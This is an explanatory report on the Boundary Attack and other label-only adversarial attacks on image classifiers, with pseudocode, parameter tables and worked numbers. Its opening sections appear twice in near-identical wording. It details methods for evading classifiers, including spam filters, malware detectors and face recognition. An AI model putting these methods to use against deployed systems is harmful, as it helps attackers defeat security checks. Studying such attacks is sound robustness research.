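# The Boundary Attack and other random-walk attacks that need only a model's predicted label

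## What can an attacker do who sees only the predicted label?

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, December 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, a method for fooling image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. The attacker sends in pictures and sees only the category the program returns, not its inner workings or the confidence score. Many working systems reveal no more than this. For example, a face-recognition gate opens or stays shut, and an email provider delivers a message or rejects it.

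### Scores, labels and gradients

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel in a grey picture and three per pixel in a colour one. A grey image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 of them, and a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072. A deep neural network, the type of classifier that matters most here, passes these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic and ends with a score for every category. The scores usually take the form of probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that add up to one. The predicted label is just the category with the largest score:

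$$\text{label}(x) = \arg\max_j \, p_j(x)$$

A network that returns only its predicted label gives the same answer whether it assigned "cat" a probability of 51% or 99%. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) chose to work from labels because real attackers more often have labels than probabilities, even though they knew that labels carry less information about what the model has learned.

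The scores vary smoothly with the pixels, so each score has a gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each pixel value increases and the others stay fixed. Anyone who has the network itself can compute this gradient in a single backward pass.

Gradients make it easy to build adversarial examples, inputs that differ slightly from an ordinary one and that the model nevertheless gets wrong. Brendel and colleagues give the case of VGG-19, a well-known image network, which may correctly recognise a tiger cat and then answer "bus" after a slight change to the pixels. One of the simplest recipes is the fast gradient sign method. It takes the loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is, and moves every pixel value by the same small amount $s$ in whichever direction increases the loss:

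$$x' = x + s \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

A small change to one pixel barely affects the model's output, but thousands of small changes that all shift it in the same direction can add up and change the predicted label.

### How large is a perturbation?

The perturbation is the difference between the adversarial image and the original image, and an attacker wants it small. The usual measure in this literature is the L2 distance, the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers:

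$$\|x' - x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

The mean squared error (MSE) is this distance squared and divided by the number of values $N$, so it can be compared across images of different sizes. Brendel and colleagues score an attack by its median MSE over a set of test images.

An MSE is easier to interpret as a change in brightness. Screens and image files commonly use 256 grey levels, from 0 to 255. If pixels are scaled to run from 0 to 1, an MSE of $10^{-5}$ has a square root of about 0.0032, which multiplied by 255 is a typical change of about 0.8 of a grey level. For an image with 3,072 values, the L2 distance is then about 0.18. Brendel and colleagues describe their pixels as running from 0 to 255, but the distances they report make sense only on the scale from 0 to 1. Because the MSE is an average, a faint haze over the whole picture can have the same MSE as a few conspicuous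 specks.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, say "dalmatian" for a picture of a cat. The smallest perturbation that achieves the targeted goal is at least as large as the smallest one that achieves the untargeted goal, because any image the classifier labels "dalmatian" is also one it doesn't label "cat". In both settings, an image is "adversarial" if the model's output for it meets the attacker's chosen condition. A correctly labelled photograph of a dalmatian is therefore adversarial if the attacker's original image was a cat, and the attack can start from it.

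### Four kinds of attack

Brendel and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker can see. Gradient-based attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, are at one end because they need access to the model itself. Security researchers call this the white-box setting and everything else black-box.

Score-based attacks don't need access to the model's internals, but they do need its probabilities or raw scores. To estimate the gradient, the attacker raises one pixel value by a small step $h$, queries the model again (a query is one input sent and one answer received), and divides the change in the score by $h$. Estimating the full gradient for a 32 × 32 colour image this way takes 3,073 queries, one for the original image and one for each of its 3,072 pixel values. More efficient methods need fewer.

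In a transfer-based attack, the attacker computes gradients on a surrogate, a model they own that stands in for the target. They use these gradients to build adversarial examples, then try them on the target. This often works because networks that perform the same task tend to make related mistakes. The traditional version requires training data similar to the target's.

The last group of attacks uses only the predicted label. Brendel and colleagues call these attacks "decision-based", and another common name is "hard-label". This report uses "label-only".

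## What can an attacker do who sees only the predicted label?

The Boundary Attack is a method for fooling image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced it in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (December 2017). The attacker submits pictures and sees only the category the program assigns to each, not its inner workings or confidence scores. Many working systems reveal only their decision. For example, a face-recognition gate opens or stays shut, and an email provider delivers a message or rejects it.

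### Scores, labels and gradients

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel in a grey picture and three per pixel in a colour one. A grey image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 of them, and a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072. A deep neural network, the type of classifier that matters most here, passes these numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic and ends with a score for every category. The scores usually take the form of probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that add up to one. The predicted label is just the category with the largest score:

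$$\text{label}(x) = \arg\max_j \, p_j(x)$$

This last step discards the probabilities, so a network that gives "cat" 51% returns the same label as one that gives it 99%. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used labels because real attackers have them more often than probabilities, accepting that labels carry less information about what the model has learned.

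The scores vary smoothly with the pixel values, so each score has a gradient. The gradient lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which the score rises when that value increases and the others stay fixed. Anyone who has the network can compute the whole gradient in a single backward pass.

Gradients make it easy to build adversarial examples, inputs that differ slightly from an ordinary one and that the model nevertheless gets wrong. Brendel and colleagues give the case of VGG-19, a well-known image network, which might correctly recognise a tiger cat and then answer "bus" after a slight change to the pixels. One of the simplest recipes is the fast gradient sign method. It takes the loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is, and moves every pixel value by the same small amount $s$ in whichever direction increases the loss:

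$$x' = x + s \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

A small change to one pixel barely affects the model's output, but thousands of such changes that all shift the output in the same direction can add up to change the predicted label.

### How large is a perturbation?

The perturbation is the difference between the adversarial image and the original image, and an attacker wants it small. The usual measure for the Boundary Attack and its relatives is the L2 distance, the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers:

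$$\|x' - x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

Squaring this distance and dividing by the number of values $N$ gives the mean squared error (MSE), which can be compared across images of different sizes. Brendel and colleagues score an attack by its median MSE over a set of test images.

An MSE is easier to interpret when converted into grey levels. Image files commonly use 256 of them, from 0 to 255. With pixels scaled to run from 0 to 1, an MSE of $10^{-5}$ has a square root of about 0.0032, and multiplying by 255 gives a typical change of about 0.8 of one grey level. For an image with 3,072 values, that corresponds to an L2 distance of about 0.18. (Brendel and colleagues describe their pixels as running from 0 to 255, but the distances they report make sense only on the scale from 0 to 1.) Because the MSE is an average, a faint haze over the whole picture can have the same MSE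 as a few conspicuous specks.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular one, such as "dalmatian" for a picture of a cat. The smallest perturbation that achieves the targeted goal is at least as large as the smallest that achieves the untargeted one, because "dalmatian" is itself a wrong label. In both settings, "adversarial" means only that the model's output meets the attacker's chosen condition. An ordinary, correctly labelled photograph of a dalmatian is therefore adversarial if the attacker's original image shows a cat.

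### Four kinds of attack

Brendel and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker can see. Gradient-based attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, require access to the model itself. Security researchers call this the white-box setting and all other settings black-box.

Score-based attacks need the model's probabilities or raw scores, but not its internals. They estimate the gradient numerically by raising one pixel value by a small step $h$, querying the model again (a query is one input sent and one answer received), and dividing the change in the score by $h$. Repeating this for every pixel value in a 32 × 32 colour image takes 3,072 queries, plus one for the original image.

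Transfer-based attacks rely on a surrogate model, which the attacker owns and uses to approximate the target. The attacker computes gradients on the surrogate to build adversarial examples, then tries them on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses, but it usually requires training data similar to the target's.

Label-only attacks use the model's final decision and nothing else. Brendel and colleagues call them decision-based, and "hard-label" is another common name.

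Researchers still divide the field this way, though they disagree about which black-box attack deserves most attention. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) singles out transfer attacks because they require no contact with the attacked model. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust* (2026) treats score-based and label-only attacks as the most realistic setting. Presumably, an attacker with plenty of similar data, facing a service that watches its users closely, would prefer a surrogate, while one with no data and an open service would prefer queries.

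### Why a label gives so little to go on

Suppose a network labels a picture "cat" with a probability of 97%. An attacker who can read scores brightens one pixel slightly, sees the probability fall to 96.99%, and knows that the change helps. An attacker who sees only labels gets "cat" both times. The same happens for nearly every other pixel, so 3,072 probes may all return "cat" and reveal nothing about the slope. The label is a step function of the image, constant almost everywhere and changing only at a surface in input space called the decision boundary. Where the label is constant, a numerical estimate of the gradient is zero.

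The attacker also cannot tell which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding. Dang, Huang and Chang (2017), in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, describe this problem for malware detectors that only accept or reject a file, where the answers don't show which of several rejected files is closest to acceptance. In an untargeted attack, each query reveals only whether that exact image is adversarial.

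The label becomes informative at the boundary. Given the original image and any adversarial image, however different, an attacker can query the midpoint between them, keep the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeat. Ten queries locate a crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length. But this measures the distance to the boundary in only one direction, and an image with thousands of values can be changed in a huge number of directions.

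### Label-only attacks before December 2017

Attackers and researchers had met this problem before, mostly in spam filtering. Brendel and colleagues cite *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) among the earlier decision-based attacks, but that classification is questionable. The paper models spam filtering as a game in which both sides know all the relevant parameters, including the filter's probabilities, so the spammer can calculate the easiest disguise for a message without sending any queries.

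Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and instead gave the attacker yes-or-no queries. Their main target was the linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of a message by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and changes the features of the first into those of the second, one at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. Starting right beside the threshold, the attacker then varies every other feature in turn. How far a feature must move to flip the label reveals its relative weight. The best disguise changes the feature with the most weight relative to how much the attacker minds changing it.

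This recipe suits features that vary continuously. For features that are simply present or absent, such as words, Lowd and Meek used a different search. It starts from the legitimate message and repeatedly removes or swaps its differences from the spam, as long as the filter still lets the result through. They tried it on two filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. Over half the time, the disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the attacker's word list, and the worst case took more than six million.

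Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to classifiers for which one of the two classes is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Suppose that the blocked class is convex and that the attacker measures distance from the original message by adding up the sizes of the changes to all features (the L1 distance). The messages within a given distance then form a diamond-like shape with two corners per feature. If the filter blocks every corner, it must also block everything in between, because the blocked class is convex. The attacker can therefore test a whole region by querying its corners, then adjust the region's size by binary search.

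The guarantee does not carry over to photographs. Under the L2 distance the diamond becomes a ball, which has no corners, and Nelson and colleagues show that the search can then require a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. When the accepted class is the convex one, their method samples by a random walk that needs only yes-or-no answers. This walk is an early relative of the one in the Boundary Attack. The number of queries grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features, which for 3,072 pixel values is about $10^{17}$, ignoring constant factors. A deep network also does not provide the convex region these methods need. Its slopes change from place to place, so weights measured near one image with Lowd and Meek's method may not hold near another.

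Brendel and colleagues considered the most relevant earlier attack to be one that trains a surrogate on the target's own answers. Papernot and colleagues used this approach against a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service that returned only labels. They wrote 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad, had the service label them, and trained a surrogate on the labelled images. They then made a new image from each one by moving it a small step in the direction that most affected the surrogate's output for its label, added the new images to the set, had the service label them, and trained again. After six rounds, each of which doubled the set, they had 6,400 images.

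The surrogate classified only 67% of digits correctly, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial digits built on it. Starting instead from 150 digits from a standard test collection raised the misclassification rate to 84.24%. Both results used the fast gradient sign method with a step of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 grey levels per pixel. People can still read such digits, but the change is obvious. The method also depends on sensible starting images. When Papernot and colleagues queried the service with random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn.

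They repeated the attack on small photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign, and between 64% and 69% of the adversarial images transferred. But traffic signs of one kind look much alike, as do handwritten copies of one digit. Brendel and colleagues objected that nobody had shown the approach working on more varied collections such as ImageNet, a large set of photographs in which a single category may cover very different scenes.

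Security researchers were meanwhile attacking malware detectors and similar systems using only the predicted label. To replace the missing score, Dang and colleagues applied random edits to a malicious PDF file and counted the steps until the detector accepted it, and separately the steps until a sandbox (an isolated test machine) showed that the file was no longer harmful. They used the difference between the two counts as a score to choose which candidates to edit further. All 500 of their files eventually evaded both of the detectors they tested. When they made one detector stricter and limited the attack to 2,500 queries, it succeeded on 62% of files, compared with 50% for a rival method that used the detector's real scores.

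Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, probed classifiers with 1,000 inputs, observing only whether each was accepted or rejected, and then generated new inputs around the accepted ones. Across ten datasets, linear models accepted an average of 97.7% of these new inputs. The attack also worked on Google's prediction service.

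Neither result provides much evidence about attacks on images, where the hard part is staying close to one particular picture while searching through thousands of dimensions. The malware attack needs a sandbox to confirm that the file still works, and it doesn't limit how much the file can differ from the original. Sethi and Kantardzic look for any input that the classifier accepts, and their datasets have between 8 and 61 features.

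The crudest remaining option works on any network. The attacker picks a random direction, moves away from the original image until the label changes, and stops. Brendel and colleagues note that the resulting perturbations are highly visible, and orders of magnitude larger than those of other attacks. Much of this is due to geometry. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance $d$, a step in a random direction in $N$ dimensions advances only about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its length along the shortest route, so the attacker must travel roughly $d\sqrt{N}$. That is about 55 times the shortest distance for a 32 × 32 colour image, and about 390 times for a 224 × 224 one, a common size for ImageNet networks. The search ends on the decision boundary, where small changes flip the label. The Boundary Attack also starts from an adversarial image far from the original, but then follows the boundary towards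 the original.

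## How does the Boundary Attack work?

The Boundary Attack starts from an adversarial image that looks nothing like the original. It repeatedly draws a random candidate slightly closer to the original, sends it to the model, and replaces the current image with it only if the predicted label still counts as adversarial. The current image is therefore always adversarial. Rejected candidates use up queries without changing the image. After enough accepted candidates, the image looks like the original to a person, but the model still gives it the wrong label.

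Each candidate is called a proposal, and it is drawn from the proposal distribution. This is a form of rejection sampling, which draws from a distribution that is easy to sample and discards every draw that fails some condition. The surviving draws follow the original distribution restricted to that condition. Here the condition is that the proposal is adversarial, and checking it takes one query to the model. Draws in textbook rejection sampling are independent, but the Boundary Attack starts each proposal from the last accepted one, which makes the sampling a random walk.

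Brendel and colleagues give a minimal version of the algorithm with one test per proposal, then describe a second test in the text. The version below includes both tests. The original image is `x` and the current adversarial image is `x'`. The function `clip` replaces any pixel value outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one.

```
x' ← any adversarial image
repeat until ε is almost zero or the queries run out:
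    d ← distance between x' and x
    η ← one Gaussian random number per pixel value
    η ← η rescaled to length δ · d
    s ← clip(x' + η)
    s ← s shifted along its line to x until its distance from x is d
    s ← clip(s)
    query the model with s
    if s is adversarial:
        p ← s moved towards x by the fraction ε of its distance
        query the model with p
        if p is adversarial:
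            x' ← p
    from time to time: adjust δ and ε to the share of successes
return x'
```

### Finding a starting image

An untargeted attack can start from random noise. The attacker draws every pixel value uniformly at random between 0 and 255, and draws again if the model gives the noise the same label as the original image. This starting point is far from the original. For a 32 × 32 colour image with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the average L2 distance from noise is about 16 if the original is plain mid-grey, and larger for any other image. A distance of 16 means a typical difference of 74 grey levels in each pixel value.

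A model rarely assigns noise to one particular class out of many, so a targeted attack starts from any image that the model assigns to the target class. The attack therefore assumes, as Brendel and colleagues state, that the attacker knows at least one perturbation, however large, that makes the image adversarial.

Brendel and colleagues released the attack as part of Foolbox, a Python library of adversarial attacks. This version starts closer to the original image than the one in the paper. By default, its untargeted attack blends the original image with noise, increasing the proportion of noise until the label changes. It allows up to 1,000 noise images and 1,000 blending steps. According to Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* documentation, the first implementation also lets the user supply a starting image, which is how a targeted attack begins, or name another attack that will produce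 one.

A thousand blending steps can take a thousand queries. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) used far fewer in *Guessing Smart*. For each targeted attack, they picked, from a collection of photographs, the image of the target class closest to the original. They then found the decision boundary by binary search along the line between the two, typically in under ten queries. By comparison, if every accepted step of the random walk brings the image 1% closer to the original, halving the distance takes 69 accepted steps, plus the rejected ones.

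### Drawing a proposal

The proposal distribution determines which directions the walk explores, so it strongly affects the attack's efficiency. The best choice depends on the model and the type of data, but Brendel and colleagues found that a very simple distribution worked surprisingly well on every image problem they tried.

Ideally, the attack would draw each proposal from a maximum entropy distribution, meaning one that is as random as possible, within three constraints. Here $d = \|x' - x\|_2$ is the current distance and $\eta$ is the change that the proposal makes to the current image.

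1. Every pixel value stays in the permitted range: $0 \le x'_i + \eta_i \le 255$.
2. The change has a fixed size relative to the current distance: $\|\eta\|_2 = \delta \cdot d$.
3. The change reduces the distance to the original by a fixed fraction: $d - \|x' + \eta - x\|_2 = \epsilon \cdot d$.

(The paper's pseudocode defines the distance as the squared L2 distance. Constraint 2 would then set a length equal to a squared length, so the plain distance must be the intended one.)

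Both step sizes are relative, so the attack takes shorter steps as the current image gets closer to the original. Constraint 2 places the proposal on a sphere of radius $\delta d$ around the current image, and constraint 3 places it on a sphere of radius $(1-\epsilon)d$ around the original, so the proposal must lie where the two spheres meet. This intersection is a circle in three dimensions and a much larger set in thousands of dimensions, which leaves many proposals to choose from at random. The spheres meet only if $\epsilon \le \delta$. If the two are equal, the spheres touch at a single point on the straight line to the original, so the proposal is no longer random.

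Sampling directly from this distribution is difficult, so Brendel and colleagues approximate it in stages. They first draw a number for each pixel value independently from a Gaussian (bell curve), which makes every direction equally likely. The resulting vector has a length of about $\sqrt{N}$, or 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image. They then rescale it to length $\delta d$ and clip the result.

Only about 1/55 of this move typically points along the line to the original, towards it or away from it, for the same reason that searching in random directions is so inefficient. The rest is sideways. A sideways move in a straight line still increases the distance slightly, just as walking along a tangent takes you off a circle. The second stage corrects this by projecting the point back onto the sphere of radius $d$ around the original. The result is the orthogonal step, a sideways move that leaves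 the distance unchanged. The last stage, the inward step, moves the image towards the original by the fraction $\epsilon$ of its distance.

The code is slightly more exact than this description. According to Brunner and colleagues, the default version removes the part of the random draw that points along the line to the original before rescaling the draw, so every orthogonal step starts out exactly perpendicular to that line.

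The shortcut always satisfies constraint 1. Clipping puts every pixel value in the permitted range, and the inward step keeps it there because every image on the line between two permitted images is also permitted. If clipping changes nothing, the proposal is exactly as close to the original as constraint 3 requires. Otherwise it is at least as close, because the original's pixel values are all in range, so moving an out-of-range value to the limit brings it nearer to the original's value.

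Constraint 2 holds only approximately. Brendel and colleagues write that it does so for high-dimensional inputs and small $\delta$ and $\epsilon$, but $\epsilon$ must also be much smaller than $\delta$. This is because the shortcut moves sideways by $\delta$ and then inward by $\epsilon$, which makes the total move longer than $\delta$. The published code starts with both at 0.01. At those settings, the ideal distribution would allow only a move straight towards the original, whereas the shortcut moves at about 45 degrees to that line and covers 1.41 times the permitted length. In practice, $\delta$ is the size of the sideways move, although the paper introduces it as the length of the whole perturbation.

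### One step in numbers

Suppose the current image is at distance 10 from the original, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. For a 32 × 32 colour image on the 0-to-1 scale, a typical pixel value then differs from the original by 46 grey levels. Suppose also that the sideways draw is exactly perpendicular and that clipping changes nothing.

| Stage | Distance from the original | Distance from the current image |
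|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 10 | 0 |
| After the sideways move of length 0.1 × 10 = 1 | $\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 10.05$ | 1 |
| After projection onto the sphere | 10 | 0.996 |
| After the inward step of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.996 |

Constraint 2 asks for a total move of exactly 1, so here the error is 0.4%.

The sideways part of this step is ten times as long as the inward part. It changes a typical pixel value by 4.6 grey levels but keeps the image at the same distance from the original, because the projection removes some of the old difference to offset the new noise. After the whole step, 98.5% of the old difference remains, while the total distance is 99% of what it was. Repeated steps therefore make the starting picture disappear. If a targeted attack begins with a photograph of a dalmatian, for example, each accepted step fades the dalmatian a little faster than it shrinks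 the perturbation, and random-looking noise makes up the rest of the perturbation.

If this proposal is adversarial, the attack accepts it, and the next step starts at 9.9, uses a sideways move of 0.99, and ends at 9.801. Each accepted step multiplies the distance by 0.99. If $\epsilon$ never shrank, 459 accepted steps would cut the distance a hundredfold, from 10 to just under 0.1, since $0.99^{459} \approx 0.0099$, and would cut the mean squared error by a factor of ten thousand. If the accepted steps were otherwise random, the dalmatian would by then account for only about a tenth of the length of the remaining difference.

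To estimate the number of queries, suppose half of the orthogonal steps stay adversarial, and half of the inward steps that follow them do too. One proposal in four then succeeds. Each proposal takes one and a half queries on average, because the second query happens only if the first succeeds. An accepted step therefore takes six queries on average, and the hundredfold reduction takes about 2,754. Brunner and colleagues say a high-quality result usually takes hundreds of thousands. Most of the gap arises because $\epsilon$ has to shrink as the walk closes in and runs out of room to move inward.

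### How the step sizes adapt

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs, because steps that are too large produce proposals that are nearly all classified correctly, while steps that are too small produce proposals that nearly all succeed but make almost no progress. Each proposal takes two queries. The first tests the image after the orthogonal step alone, and the attack uses the results of these queries to adjust $\delta$. The second tests the same image after the inward step, and the attack uses those results to adjust $\epsilon$.

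The inspiration came from trust region methods in numerical optimisation. These use a simple approximation of a complicated function within a certain radius, which they widen when the approximation predicts well and narrow when it doesn't. The Boundary Attack approximates the decision boundary as flat, and $\delta$ is the radius.

If the current image lies on a flat boundary that slants relative to the line to the original, about 50% of orthogonal steps should stay adversarial. This is because the attack is equally likely to draw a sideways direction and its opposite, and exactly one of the two leads into the adversarial region. A much lower share means that the boundary bends noticeably within the length of a step, and Brendel and colleagues then reduce $\delta$. If the share is close to 50% or higher, they increase $\delta$, because longer sideways steps explore more. Raising $\delta$ even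 at 50% keeps pushing it towards the largest size at which the boundary still looks flat.

At the beginning the share can be well above one half, because a noise image may lie deep inside the adversarial region, where almost any small change leaves the label wrong. Both step sizes then grow, and the walk moves quickly towards the boundary. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same two phases, first towards the boundary and then along it.

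The rule for $\epsilon$ is looser. The attack lowers $\epsilon$ if too few inward steps succeed and raises it if too many do. Brendel and colleagues don't say how many is too many, but the review also gives 50% as the target here. The possible size of an inward step depends on the angle of the boundary near the current image. A successful orthogonal step usually leaves some space between the image and the boundary, and the inward step uses it up. This space usually shrinks as the image approaches the original, so $\epsilon$ falls.

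The attack has converged when $\epsilon$ reaches zero, or in practice when it becomes tiny. At that point, no small move brings the image closer to the original while keeping it adversarial. A closer adversarial image may still exist elsewhere along the boundary, beyond the reach of small steps. When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on the same image, the runs ended in essentially two different places, at similar distances from the original.

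### What the code adds

The paper doesn't give the starting values of $\delta$ and $\epsilon$, the factor by which they change or the value of $\epsilon$ that counts as zero, all of which an implementation needs. The documentation of the two Foolbox versions lists them, calling the orthogonal step the "spherical step" and the inward one the "source step". Brunner and colleagues, who had much smaller query budgets in mind, chose different values.

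| Setting | Foolbox, first implementation | Foolbox, later version | Brunner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting $\delta$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Starting $\epsilon$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Adjustment | multiply or divide by 1.5 | multiply or divide by 1.5 | shrink both after repeated failures, reset after a success |
| Limit | 5,000 iterations with up to 25 trial directions each | 25,000 steps | 15,000 queries |

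The later Foolbox version stops when $\epsilon$ falls below $10^{-7}$. It starts $\epsilon$ at 0.01 and divides it by 1.5 at each reduction, so stopping this way takes 29 more reductions than increases. Many runs will reach the step limit first. Brendel and colleagues report an average of 1.2 million queries per image for one ImageNet network, far more than either default allows. A distance measured with the default settings may therefore come from an unfinished walk, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

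The later version also differs from the first in ways that matter mostly at the end of a run. It no longer performs an additional check before declaring convergence, images in the same batch can influence each other slightly, and it drops the 64-bit arithmetic that the first implementation used by default. The lower precision matters because the last steps are so small. If a typical pixel value differs from the original by 0.003 and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-7}$, the inward step changes that value by $3 \times 10^{-10}$. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers around 0.5 are about a hundred times further apart than that, so the rounding error is much larger than the step.

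*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* gives fuller pseudocode than the Boundary Attack paper and differs from it in two ways. It treats $\delta$ as an absolute length, whereas the paper and the code make it a fraction of the current distance. It also draws a group of candidates in each round, measures the share that succeed, and moves to the closest adversarial one. Choosing the closest helps little, because all the candidates have taken the same inward step and so are equally far from the original, unless clipping has brought some nearer. Using a group does give a success rate immediately, and the candidates can be processed in parallel.

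The weak point of the adjustment scheme is that estimating this success rate reliably takes many queries. If the true rate is 50%, a sample of twenty tests will give 30% or less about one time in seventeen, and the attack will then shrink a step size that was fine. When Brunner and colleagues ran the attack with fewer than 15,000 queries, they found the estimates so noisy that the adjustment did more harm than good. They concluded that the original scheme suits an attacker who wants the smallest possible perturbation rather than fast early progress.

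Their replacement needs no statistics. It counts consecutive failures and reduces both step sizes as the count rises. After a success, or after 50 failures in a row, both return to their starting values. This reacts quickly in the early stages, but it wastes queries after about the first 10,000, because the attack keeps returning to starting values that are by then too large.

They also made the steps flatter. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.002$, a proposal heads only about two degrees inward from the sideways direction, compared with 45 degrees for the Foolbox defaults. More proposals succeed and the walk gets stuck less often, but each accepted step reduces the distance less. If $\epsilon$ never shrank, a hundredfold reduction in distance would take 2,301 accepted steps, compared with 459 for the defaults. Even so, Brunner and colleagues got better results from the plain Boundary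 Attack than earlier papers had, and thought that their starting images or settings might be the reason. Brendel and colleagues describe the attack as needing almost no tuning, which seems fair for an attacker who can make a million queries but doubtful for one limited to ten thousand.

### What counts as adversarial?

The Boundary Attack does not depend on a particular definition of "adversarial". It needs only a yes-or-no decision at each test, which a function called the adversarial criterion makes from the model's output. Besides untargeted and targeted misclassification, Brendel and colleagues list top-k misclassification, in which the true label must be missing from the model's k highest-ranked answers. A criterion can also set a threshold on a confidence score. The attack then needs a model that reveals scores, but it still uses only whether the score is above or below the threshold.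 For speech recognition, where the output is a sentence, the criterion could be that more than half of the words are wrong.

The Boundary Attack never measures how much the output changed, so an abrupt criterion such as "the sentence contains this word" works as well as any other. Gradient-based attacks need a smooth quantity to increase or decrease, which such a criterion doesn't provide. To start the Boundary Attack, the attacker only needs to find one image that meets the criterion.

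Brunner and colleagues treat the criterion as part of the model, so that the combination is a new classifier with two answers. They wanted Google's image-labelling service to mistake a person for a bear, but they didn't know its full list of labels. Their criterion required the top label to contain "bear", so that "grizzly bear" and "brown bear" would count too, and required that "face", "facial expression", "skin" and "person" appear nowhere in the output. Someone who wants a dog labelled as a cat could likewise accept every breed of cat.

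Adding a condition to the criterion, such as the ban on "person", can never bring the nearest adversarial image closer, and accepting more labels can never push it further away. This is why a targeted attack needs at least as large a perturbation as an untargeted one. The criterion also changes the boundary that the walk follows. An untargeted walk follows the edge of the true class, whichever classes lie on the other side, while a targeted walk has to stay inside the target class, even if another wrong class is much closer to the original.

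### Starting large and shrinking

Most attacks on neural networks before 2017 began at the original image and added a perturbation until the label changed. The Boundary Attack begins with a perturbation that already fools the model and then reduces it. This reverses the approach of the gradient-based attacks that Brendel and colleagues compare it with, but their claim that it inverts the logic of essentially all previous adversarial attacks is too strong. Lowd and Meek's word-based search against spam filters also started with changes that got a message past the filter and then reduced them, guided only by yes-or-no answers. Their method worked through a list of words, whereas the Boundary Attack searches a continuous space with thousands of dimensions.

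The Boundary Attack starts with an adversarial image, so the attacker can stop at any time and use the best one found so far. An attacker who starts at the original has no adversarial image until the label changes, which may never happen. Brunner and colleagues note that transfer attacks can produce no result even after thousands of iterations. If most proposals fail, the Boundary Attack slows down but keeps the progress it has made.

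Every finished run therefore produces an adversarial image, and runs differ in how far that image is from the original. To report a success rate, one has to choose a limit on the size of the perturbation and count the runs that end below it. For ImageNet pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, Brunner and colleagues set the limit at an L2 distance of 25.89, which corresponds to changing every pixel value by 5% of the pixel range, or about 13 grey levels. A stricter limit would have given a lower success rate for the same runs.

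## Why does a random walk make progress, and why is it slow?

The Boundary Attack aims only the small inward part of each proposal. The sideways part is random, but it creates the room that the next inward step uses up. The amount of room depends on the number of pixel values $N$, because a random direction behaves very differently in 150,000 dimensions than in three.

### Almost every direction is sideways

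The squares of the $N$ components of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1. All the components have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/N$. The same is true along any fixed direction, so the part of the vector along that direction is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in size. Its distribution is approximately that of $Z/\sqrt{N}$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A 224 × 224 colour image has $N$ = 150,528 and $\sqrt{N}$ ≈ 388, so a random direction is typically within about 0.15 degrees of perpendicular to the line to the original image.

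Suppose the attack added random noise of length $\delta d$ without any inward step, where $d$ is the current distance. A perpendicular move of that length increases the squared distance by $(\delta d)^2$. To end up closer, the noise has to point inward by enough to cancel the increase, which happens only if

$$\frac{Z}{\sqrt{N}} > \frac{\delta}{2}$$

For the 224 × 224 image, this requires $Z$ to exceed 1.94 at $\delta = 0.01$, which happens in 2.6% of draws. At $\delta = 0.1$, $Z$ must exceed 19.4, and the chance of that is about one in $10^{83}$.

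Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, turned this observation into a theorem. Their noise follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2 C$. The number $\sigma$ sets the overall size of the noise, and the matrix $C$ sets how much it varies in each direction. If $\lambda_{max}$ and $\lambda_{min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $C$ (its variances in the most and least variable directions), Theorem 1 reads

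$$P(\text{the noise gives a closer adversarial image}) \le \frac{4\,\lambda_{max}\, d^2}{\sigma^2\, \lambda_{min}^2\, N^2}$$

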